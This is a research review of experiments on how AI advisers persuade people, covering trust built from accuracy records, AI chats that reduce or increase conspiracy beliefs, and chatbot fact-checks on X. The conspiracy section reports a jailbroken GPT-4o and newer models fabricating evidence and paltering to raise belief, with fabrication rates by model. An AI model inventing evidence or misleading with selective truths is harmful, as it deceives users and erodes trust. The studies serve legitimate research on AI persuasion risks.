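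Among the 263 people who received advice, a perfect record made the AI more persuasive but did not significantly help human advisers. On the last question, 90% switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

Cue validity alone can't easily explain this result, because a person and an AI that have each been right four times out of four are equally good signals. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently, and so treat an AI's past success as a better guide to its next answer. That would require people to recognise the AI, and 94% of those who talked to it did. But 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI, and they were no more likely to switch than those who recognised the human.

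Another suggestion is that human advisers weakened the effect of their record by explaining their answers badly. They were ordinary people arguing for assigned answers, often on subjects they didn't understand. Even when their answer was right, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One correctly argued that a helium balloon moves forward in an accelerating car, but explained that helium "makes it defy gravity". People rated human advisers with a perfect record as seldom wrong, but considered them much less reliable than the AI with the same record (4.3 against 5.4 out of 7). They evidently recognised that an adviser had been right, but didn't trust that person to understand the next question.

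The comparison is therefore between a knowledgeable AI and people who mostly lacked its knowledge. An expert with a good record might have gained as much as the AI did.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, before the AI had any record, 83% of the people it disagreed with switched, and the later rise to 90% was not statistically significant. But 83% is too high a starting point, because the AI was arguing for the truth in most of these conversations. The group whose AI was right half of the time gives a fairer starting point of 74%. Compared with this, a perfect record raised the switch rate by 16 points and a mixed record lowered it by 19. The rise was statistically significant here, but not in a similar comparison that used more of the first conversations. A good record may well have helped,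 though Jones and colleagues are right that people readily followed the AI before it had a record.

### Whether the truth is easier to defend

If wrong answers are harder to argue for, people have some protection even when nobody tells them what is right. Jones and colleagues call this a truth advantage, meaning that an adviser persuades more people of true claims than of false ones. Their evidence for it is mixed:

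| Evidence | Persuaded when the adviser was right | Persuaded when the adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, last question | 76% | 82% |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first conversation | 84% | 57% |
| Experiment 3, first four conversations, no feedback | 81% | 48% |
| Experiment 3, first four hints, no feedback | 25% | 32% |
| Experiment 4, last question, AI | 78% | 63% |
| Experiment 4, last question, human | 65% | 33% |

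True answers were not significantly more persuasive than false ones on the last question in Experiments 1 and 2, where people were unsure of their answers. This advantage did appear in the early conversations, which were about answers people felt sure of. In the first conversations of Experiment 3, however, people without feedback were almost as easy to persuade of false answers (59%) as of true ones (65%). In Experiment 4, the advantage was significant for human advisers but marginal for the AI (p = 0.060). These two advantages did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that arguing for the truth helps human advisers more than it helps an AI.

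People's confidence in their answers explains much of the variation. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the AI's record couldn't affect the comparison. They estimated the truth advantage, which is how much more often the AI succeeded with people whose answer was wrong than with people whose answer was right, at about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%. Most of the increase came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's estimated success rate fell from 82% to 60%, compared with a fall from 83% to 77% for people who were wrong. People who are sure and right often know why they are right, and can use that knowledge against a bad argument.

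Bare hints showed no truth advantage, which fits this explanation, because a hint contains no argument for a knowledgeable person to find fault with. In a conversation she can question the AI, and it may contradict itself when defending a false answer. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for falsehoods, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for the truth. Without the few conversations that included concessions, the truth advantage in the combined analysis was just short of significance (p = 0.053). The advantage may still be real, since good objections from participants may have caused the concessions.

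The experiments can't show that truth itself made the AI more persuasive, because the true answer was usually also the one the model would have given without being told what to argue. The model may be better at defending what it has learned to say. If so, a model trained on false information could have an advantage when arguing for falsehoods.

The study by Liu and colleagues also points to a truth advantage, although the raw changes in accuracy seem to show the opposite. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. But people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so accuracy had much more room to fall than to rise. The gain was about 41% of the greatest possible gain, while the loss was about 22% of the greatest possible loss. For human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the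 figures were 26% and 11%. This gap between gains and losses may partly exist because people tend to be surer of their answers when they are right.

A truth advantage of this size offers limited protection. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people gave only 21% of their original answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People also tend to consult an AI about questions they can't answer confidently, where the advantage was close to zero.

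### Noticing errors without relying on the AI less

At the end of each experiment, participants rated their adviser. In Experiment 1, they recognised that the always-wrong AI had a bad record. On a scale from 1 to 7 for how often the adviser had said something incorrect, they gave the always-right AI 3.0 and the always-wrong AI 5.6. They rated the always-wrong AI at only 2.5 for whether they would follow its advice in a real situation, although 61% had just followed it.

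Some people in Experiment 2 seem to have noticed the AI's errors without seeing the correct answers. Participants rated the always-wrong AI 4.0 for errors and the always-right one 3.0. When the AI disagreed with them during the first four conversations, 83% switched to the always-right AI's answer and 53% to the always-wrong AI's. But they were then equally likely to follow the next answer from either AI.

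Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. This is understandable, because a disagreement doesn't show who is wrong. The always-wrong AI disagreed with the person in two conversations and agreed with her in two others, where she had no way of knowing that she and the AI were both wrong. People gave these ratings after the last question, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just decided.

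In Experiment 3, people who received no feedback did not rate the always-wrong AI as significantly more error-prone, but they found it less persuasive and more deceptive. It is therefore unclear how much people notice an AI's errors on their own.

Even with feedback, people could not tell why the AI was wrong. In Experiment 1, they rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations for the always-wrong AI's answers. The distinction matters because an AI that makes mistakes will sometimes be right by accident or do better on another subject, while one instructed to mislead can give wrong answers selectively.

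Across Experiments 1 to 3, people who said they disliked effortful thinking were somewhat easier for the AI to persuade. People who reported more training in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the beginning, but no better at resisting the AI. Other experiments found similar results for medical knowledge and self-rated expertise, although the researchers here also relied on people's own descriptions of their training.

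### Students, scripted advisers and missing feedback

The finding that people don't learn without feedback comes entirely from psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Experiment 4 had older participants from across the country, but everyone who received advice also saw the correct answers. The students also weren't rewarded for accuracy, so they had less reason to think hard about the AI's record.

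The AI was also unlike an ordinary assistant because it was instructed to win people's trust, argue for the assigned answer and never change its position. An ordinary assistant makes mistakes without trying to persuade anyone of them, may correct itself when a user objects, and is unlikely to be wrong five times in a row on unrelated questions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an AI that someone has set up to mislead people than about normal errors. They do show that such an AI can keep its influence without first giving good advice, as long as nobody reveals the correct answers.

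Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely as fast or clear as it was in these experiments. A person who follows an AI's financial advice may wait years for the result and still not know whether the advice or the market was responsible. She may never learn whether a claim about history or politics is correct unless she looks it up. An article from Brock University points out that few people check the sources, and cites an assessment led by the BBC in 18 countries that found a significant problem in almost half of AI assistants' answers about the news.

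Immediate feedback may not be enough to stop people following faulty AI advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant whose advice was sometimes faulty. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, half of the 450 participants in one experiment could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice more often than the others did (42% of the time compared with 20%), but still less than half the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the bonus.

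## Conversations that argue for and against conspiracy claims

The deceptive explanations for news headlines were a sentence or two long, and every reader saw the same ones. In a conversation, a person can say why she believes something, and the AI can answer that reason. Conversation seems to make an AI more persuasive, since in Jones and colleagues' experiment, students switched to the AI's answer more than twice as often after a chat as after a bare hint.

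The best-known experiments on such conversations are about conspiracy theories, which blame events on secret plots by powerful people. Many psychologists think people believe these theories to satisfy needs, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group. If so, facts should do little to change their beliefs.

### Rating a belief in one's own words

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which that participant then rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only people whose first rating was 50 or higher.

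In the first experiment, a random 60% of these believers discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The AI had their reasons and rating, and its instructions were to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The other 40% discussed a neutral topic with it. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes, and everyone then rated the sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. People selected for their high ratings tend to give lower ones when asked again (regression to the mean), but the control groups' ratings fell by only 1% and 3% of their starting level, so this explains little of the drop.

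Most people still leaned toward their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed it ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect on belief was smaller, at about 6 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to them. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the needs behind such beliefs remain even when the beliefs weaken.

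These figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers told *Science* that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. They reported that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. In September 2026 they added corrected data to the archive *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), which covers 2,094 people and whose summary still gives a drop of about 20%. The exact point values may change a little, but the main result appears to hold. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*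 that he and his students have reproduced it in two independent experiments.

### The same AI arguing the other way

An AI that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might be just as good at talking them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. They chose undecided people so that the two groups would be comparable, which they would not have been if the AI had talked believers out of theories and sceptics into them.

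The researchers instructed the AI to make the most compelling case it could, argue as a confident expert and persist if the conversation drifted. They also allowed it to invent evidence. The first experiment used a "jailbroken" version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, retrained to refuse hardly any requests. The second used the ordinary version.

In one conversation, the jailbroken AI supported the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. It cited supposed classified documents and laboratory findings of barium and aluminium in the air. The participant's rating rose from 49 to 99.

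On average, the jailbroken AI raised belief by 13.7 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against one. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The increase and decrease did not differ significantly in size for either AI, and OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference.

The jailbroken AI's effects in raising and lowering belief remain similar after accounting for how far belief could move in each direction. People started at about 55 on the scale, so the rise covered 30% of the distance to 100 and the fall covered 22% of the distance to 0. If anything, the AI was more effective when it argued for the theory.

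The limits of the scale may also help to explain why large changes of belief were more common among people who heard arguments against their theory. Belief changed by 40 points or more in 16% of them, but in only 8% of those who heard arguments for their theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing such large changes. But the average starting belief was 55, so probably more people started above 60, where a 40-point rise is impossible, than below 40, where a 40-point fall is impossible.

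These experiments had no control group, so the gap of about 26 points between the jailbroken AI's two effects is more certain than the size of either effect. But beliefs hardly changed in the control groups of the 2024 study, so both sizes are probably about right.

A more serious objection is that conspiracy theories are not always false. One common topic was the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which remains an open question, so an AI that argues for it isn't necessarily spreading a falsehood. But the AI could also promote theories that have overwhelming evidence against them. Belief that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an "inside job" rose by 19 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 26 when the AI argued against it, although only 43 people chose that topic.

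In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose whether it argued for or against their conspiracy theory, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale when it argued for the theory and by 0.37 when it argued against. People also rated the arguments in favour as stronger, perhaps because these confirmed something they already half believed. This preference may not be general. In pooled data from all four experiments, limited to conversations where the AI had followed its instructions, people rated the AI slightly better if it had argued against the theory.

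### Whether the evidence has to be true

These results could mean that evidence changes people's minds. *Just the facts* varied the conversation against conspiracy theories in eight ways with 1,297 people, and most versions worked. The same research group has since described relevant facts as the key ingredient. If facts are what persuade people, true claims should prevail in the long run, because there is more and better evidence for them.

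Alternatively, people may respond to anything that looks like a fact, such as a date, a document or a measurement, because they can't check it during a conversation. An AI that can invent such details could then argue equally well for either side.

The 2024 study can't distinguish the two readings because nobody in it heard invented evidence for comparison. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false. The similar rise and fall in the first two experiments with undecided people favour the second reading.

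The third experiment, with 818 people, gives the first interpretation some support. The researchers no longer allowed ordinary GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was as persuasive as before when it argued against conspiracy theories, but much less persuasive when it argued for them.

Part of the reason is that the AI stopped following its instructions. When it had to argue for a theory, it failed to do so in 14.8% of conversations. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it had begun to list accurate facts, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the others, the rise in belief was 64% of what ordinary GPT-4o had achieved without the restriction, or about 7.6 points. Taken together, these figures imply an average rise of

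0.852 × 7.6 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.3 points

compared with 11.9 before. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the AI's refusal to argue for the theory. On these figures, refusals account for only about half, and the rest comes from weaker arguments.

The researchers ran this experiment separately from the second one, so participants weren't randomly assigned between the two, and those in this one were eleven years younger on average. But arguing against a theory had about the same effect in both, which suggests that the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

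Accurate claims can still lead people to a false conclusion. In the first three experiments, most of the AI's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the first two, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. An AI can truthfully say that scientists have studied spraying particles into the sky to cool the planet, but leave out that this has nothing to do with the white trails behind airliners. Costello and colleagues call this use of true statements to mislead "paltering", and a fact-checker who examines one sentence at a time would miss it.

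The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Another AI program checked their factual claims. The table shows the results for three of these models and for the jailbroken GPT-4o from the first experiment. The second column gives the share of false claims among those supporting the theory.

| Model | False claims when arguing for | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
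|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | 27% | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

Among the three newer models, the one that fabricated the least raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many ways besides honesty, but nothing in the table suggests that more lying makes an AI more persuasive. The newer models' larger effects may be partly due to length, since they wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, three times as many as the jailbroken GPT-4o.

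When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. A developer can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies' models mostly followed them.

The conspiracy experiments recruited only people who were undecided. In the reasoning experiments by Jones and colleagues, true answers had an advantage mainly among people who were already confident, so the equal effects here are to be expected. They don't show that an AI could as easily persuade someone who knows the evidence for the moon landings that the landings were a hoax.

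Debunking had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After hearing arguments for it, that share rose by only about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People may be more careful about their reputation than about their private opinions. Participants never published the posts, so these results show only what they said they would do.

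The pooled data also offer evidence on whether experience with AI changes how people respond to it, a question the health experiment left open. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

### Facts without a conversation

If evidence is what changes people's minds, a list of facts might be as effective as a conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in the days after two shootings. One experiment followed the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and included 472 people whose descriptions of the event suggested that they believed, or might believe, in a conspiracy. The other followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and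 included 1,042 such people.

Half of the participants had a conversation with Google's Gemini, which tried to talk them out of their theory. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event with references to news reports. The rest debated the AI on whether cats or dogs make better companions. Gemini's training data ended before the shootings, so the researchers gave it a summary of confirmed facts, disproved rumours and open questions. In the second experiment it could also search the web. In 34 conversations it still wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered, and seven of those conversations were with people in the main analysis.

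Compared with the chat about pets, the conversation lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list alone lowered belief by only about one point more than the chat about pets.

Facts alone did little, but it is less clear what the conversation added. It answered people's own arguments, but it also took about seven minutes and, unlike a list of facts, openly tried to change their minds. More people quit during the conversation than in the other groups. The researchers cautiously assumed that those who quit had not changed their minds. Under worst-case assumptions about them, the conversation's advantage over the list was still clear in the Kirk experiment but not in the Trump one.

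The strict version of the first reading, that only facts change beliefs, does not easily explain the Trump result. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives that week, yet the conversation was nearly as effective as the one about Kirk's killer, about whom more was known. When facts were scarce, the AI relied more on asking questions, recommending credible sources and pointing out that it was too early to draw conclusions. Costello and colleagues did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't say which worked. They also suggest that a belief only a few days old may be easier to change because its holder has little evidence for it either.

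Both effects are about half as large as those in the 2024 study. One reason could be the lack of established evidence. Another could be that the newer experiments also included people who may not have believed in a conspiracy.

### AI compared with paid human persuaders

Humans can also persuade people of falsehoods. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, paid human persuaders raised quiz-takers' accuracy by about 8 points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by about 8 when they argued for wrong ones. Claude's effects were larger in both directions.

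Claude's lead over the human persuaders was larger for wrong answers in raw points (7 against 4), but somewhat larger for right answers as a share of the available distance (15 percentage points against 11). Both Claude and the human persuaders had a truth advantage in that experiment, which supports the first reading better than anything in the conspiracy experiments with undecided people. Quiz questions have definite answers that some people already know, whereas someone unsure about a secret plot has little to test the AI's claims against.

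*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments that compare how persuasive AI and human messages are. Some found AI messages at least as persuasive as human ones and others found them less persuasive. Context explained much of the variation.

### Corrections after an AI has misled someone

For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues corrected everyone who had talked to an AI that argued for a conspiracy theory. These participants first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the whole earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it. Finally, they rated their theory a third time.

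In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below its level before either conversation. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below its initial level. The researchers conclude that the correction more than undid the harm.

The starting point is an easy standard to meet, though. In the same two experiments, people who had heard only arguments against their theory ended 12 to 13 points below where they started. Those whom the AI had misled and then corrected therefore still believed their theory roughly 6 to 10 points more than this group did. The false arguments may have kept some of their influence after the correction. The gap could also exist because the correction rebutted only particular claims, while the AI arguing against a theory attacked all of it.

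In the fourth experiment, the researchers also gave the correction to people who had heard arguments against their conspiracy theory. These people's belief in the theory remained lower after the correction, so the correction did not simply return everybody to their initial level of belief.

A correction outside the laboratory will rarely be as good as this one. It came within minutes, from a system with access to exactly what the person had heard, and it included an admission that the AI had probably misled them. The experiments don't separate the effect of the admission from that of the second conversation. They also didn't test a correction that arrives weeks later, or one that covers only false claims when the AI has misled someone with true claims.

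### How long the changes last

The first experiment of the 2024 study provides the best evidence that the effect of a conversation lasts. Costello and colleagues contacted the participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The estimated change at two months was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.3 points. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but the effect would still have been 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. These figures also predate the correction of the data, but according to the summary in the corrected archive, the effect still remained after two months.

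The follow-ups to the two shootings tested whether the conversation had made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. Of the earlier participants, 270 believers answered questions about the new case. Compared with the others, those who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people.

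The Kirk experiment did not clearly repeat this result. About a month later, 872 participants answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to their suspicions about it. They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned. Neither follow-up shows whether people still doubted their original theory about the shooting.

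We don't know how long a false belief lasts after an AI has argued for it, because the researchers corrected it before the participants left. It might last as long as the scepticism in the 2024 study did, or fade sooner, since someone newly convinced that the moon landings were faked will keep coming across people and articles that contradict the belief.

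## Fact-checks by Grok, Perplexity and partisan chatbots

In most experiments so far, the AI had no political reputation. Participants read verdicts from "an AI", an invented assistant such as Theta, or ChatGPT, and everyone in a study usually got the same description of the AI. Outside the laboratory, people choose between chatbots from well-known companies, some with owners whose politics are widely known. Readers might ignore verdicts from a chatbot they think favours the other party, and too easily accept verdicts from one they think favours their own.

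### Fact-check requests on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on his social network, X. Anyone who doubts a post can tag the account in a reply, and Grok answers publicly. Perplexity, a rival AI service, has an account that works the same way. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users made to the two accounts between February and September 2025. These requests were 7.6% of all interactions with the bots. According to Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

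According to Rand, Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. But users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate Republican posts as inaccurate. Republicans who use Grok because they expect it to favour their side will therefore often be disappointed.

Grok may also be replacing Community Notes, short corrections written by volunteers on X that appear under misleading posts once enough other volunteers approve them. Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found in a working paper that there were fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch than the earlier trend predicted. Renault and colleagues saw a similar drop in proposed notes but don't claim that Grok caused it.

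### How often the bots agree

For posts that both bots rated, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. Two people who each ask their party's preferred bot about the same post could therefore get opposite answers about one time in seven. The rate may be lower for ordinary posts, because people are probably more likely to consult both bots about a claim that is hard to settle.

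Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful in a sample this size. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, but still only 64.0% of the time, so some of the bots' apparent errors must be on posts that professionals also disagree about.

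The versions of Grok that software developers can use directly did better than the account on X. Rand reports that one of them, Grok 4, had 64% agreement with fact-checkers, the same as between two fact-checkers. So a test of Grok in one setting is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

### What happened when people knew it was Grok

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues tested how fact-checks written by the bots changed people's beliefs, and whether knowing which model had written them mattered. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This comparison is loose because the effects of professional fact-checks vary and are sometimes modest.

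Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they were told it came from Grok, but not when they were told it came from Perplexity. Trust in Grok was also highly polarised.

An average can hide this kind of split. Suppose that, without a name, a fact-check moves everyone 10 points toward its verdict, and that with Grok's name on it Republicans move 13 points and Democrats 7. In a sample with equal numbers from each party, the average is still 10, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the name made no difference. The effect of the name on the party gap is

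(Republican shift − Democratic shift, with the name) − (Republican shift − Democratic shift, without it)

which is 6 points in this invented example.

The 6-point gap could come entirely from Republicans trusting the fact-check more, or entirely from Democrats trusting it less. If Republicans give Grok extra weight, they benefit more from its correct verdicts but are misled more by its mistakes, while Democrats who discount it reduce both effects.

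People seem to react to Grok's name and what they associate with it, rather than to anything in the text. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Free Systems reports that Americans who read AI models' answers to contentious political questions in 2025 judged Grok's to be the most left-wing. So someone who read Grok's answers without seeing the name might have placed it on the opposite side of politics from someone who saw only the name.

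Grok's answers may since have moved closer to its reputation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a 2026 test in which researchers made AI models name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 mostly picked Republicans, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% of its answers. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to choose when researchers asked the same question, so ordinary users may see much less of this partisan lean. Still, the party split that Renault and colleagues found could grow or shrink as the models and their reputations change.

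### A name, "an AI" or no source at all

Researchers can answer different questions by telling participants nothing about who wrote a fact-check, only that an AI wrote it, or which AI wrote it.

If participants see the text with no source, any change in their beliefs comes from the text and their guesses about who wrote it. Those guesses can be wrong. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, many people mistook a human adviser for an AI.

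Labelling an explanation "written by an AI" prompts people to apply their general opinions of AI, such as the idea that machines are neutral. These opinions seem to have little effect on average. In the pilot study by Danry and colleagues, people responded about equally to explanations labelled as coming from an AI and those labelled as coming from a human fact-checker.

Naming the chatbot lets people's opinions of the product, its owner and its users affect their judgements. An experiment that attributes the text only to "an AI" can't detect this effect, even if Grok wrote the text. It can still be a good test of the text itself, but it doesn't show how people would respond on X, where the name is always visible. The trust questions in the health experiment are limited in the same way, because they concerned an assistant without a political reputation.

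A chatbot's reputation can come from what people are told about it, as well as from its brand name. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had told people that it was biased against their party. The researchers decided who received this warning, so the result is good evidence that an AI's perceived political side affects its influence. It also means that a politician can weaken an AI's corrections by calling it biased, whether or not it is.

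Among Republicans, labels from an AI may work better than labels from human sources. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, Hegemann (2025) presented Republicans with made-up social media posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump. Some posts carried labels from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. Together, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%, and the AI labels worked best. However, Hegemann measured reactions, reposts and comments rather than belief, and people can scroll past a post they believe or comment on a post to say it is false.

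### Chatbots with left-wing and right-wing sources

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, built two chatbots with visible political leanings and let people question them. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and searched the web during the conversation. One was told to express left-leaning principles and could search only left-leaning news sites, while the other was told to express right-leaning principles and could search only right-leaning sites. The researchers listed some of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for the left-leaning one and Fox News and Breitbart for the right-leaning one, but didn't tell participants about the leanings directly. Citations were blue or red to show the source's politics.

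The chatbots' verdicts were much less partisan than their sources. Each answer had to begin with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable" and, if possible, cite a professional fact-checker such as Snopes. The left-leaning chatbot judged 88 to 91% of the headlines correctly and the right-leaning one 80 to 91%, depending on the experiment and on whether the headlines were true. The study therefore tests mostly correct verdicts presented in a partisan way, not a chatbot that calls a story false because the story is bad for its party.

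On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated how much they trusted the information in eight recent political headlines. They then asked a chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in random order, with four headlines for each chatbot. In the other, 293 people chose a chatbot and used it for all eight headlines. The table shows the average change in trust.

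| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Assigned chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A correct verdict shifted people's trust in a headline by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the scale. A wrong "False" lowered trust in true headlines as much as a correct "True" raised it. A wrong "True" raised trust in false headlines at most half as much as a correct "True" raised trust in true ones, even though false headlines started lower and had more room to rise.

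In Danry and colleagues' experiment with news headlines, too, a verdict of FALSE was about equally persuasive whether it was right or wrong, perhaps because it is easy to cast doubt on any news story.

The figures for wrong verdicts are much less certain than those for correct ones. The statistical tests imply that each figure for wrong verdicts is based on only about 50 to 140 ratings, compared with more than a thousand for each kind of correct verdict. The chatbots also tended to repeat the same mistakes whenever someone asked about a particular headline, so the wrong verdicts come from a limited set of headlines that may differ from the rest.

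### How much of the benefit came from accuracy

The chatbots improved discernment mainly because they were usually right. Suppose that a chatbot is right about 90% of headlines and wrong about the others, and that people respond as they did to the assigned chatbots. Trust in true headlines then rises by

0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 ≈ 0.74 points

and trust in false ones falls by

0.9 × 0.78 − 0.1 × 0.45 ≈ 0.66 points

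for a gain in discernment of 1.4 points. If the chatbot were right only half of the time, the same calculation would give a gain of just 0.15 points. People who could recognise and ignore every wrong verdict would still gain 0.86 points from such a chatbot, so participants' own ability to catch its errors contributed little.

The chatbots also had an unusually good chance of being right, because the researchers took all the false headlines from professional fact-checking sites and the chatbots had to consult such sites where they could. For many headlines, a chatbot could find the published verdict. It would find no such verdict for a rumour that started an hour ago, which is when someone on X is likely to ask about it.

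The verdict "Unverifiable" mostly lowered trust, but DeVerna and colleagues found that people believed false headlines more often when ChatGPT was "unsure". Web search could explain the difference. If a chatbot searches recent news and can't confirm a major political story, this is some evidence that the story is false. The older ChatGPT couldn't search, so its failure to confirm a recent story meant little. However, the averages may be largely due to chance, because the chatbots rarely gave this verdict, and trust in true headlines fell after it in one experiment and rose slightly in the other.

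### When the chatbot seems to be on the other side

He and colleagues found that it mattered surprisingly little whether a chatbot was designed to share the participant's politics. The fairest test compares participants with matching and non-matching chatbots, because the researchers decided which chatbot each person used for which headlines. Trust in true headlines rose significantly more with a matching chatbot, but the difference was tiny. If you picked one change in trust at random from each group, the matching group's would be larger only 11 percentage points more often than it would be smaller.

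The clearest effect appeared when a true headline was bad for the participant's side. The researchers asked people to place themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point political scale, and placed the headlines on the same scale using the judgements of another group. In the experiment with assigned chatbots, their regression for true headlines implies that each step of distance between a participant and the chatbot changed the gain in trust by

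0.099 − 0.051 × (distance between participant and headline)

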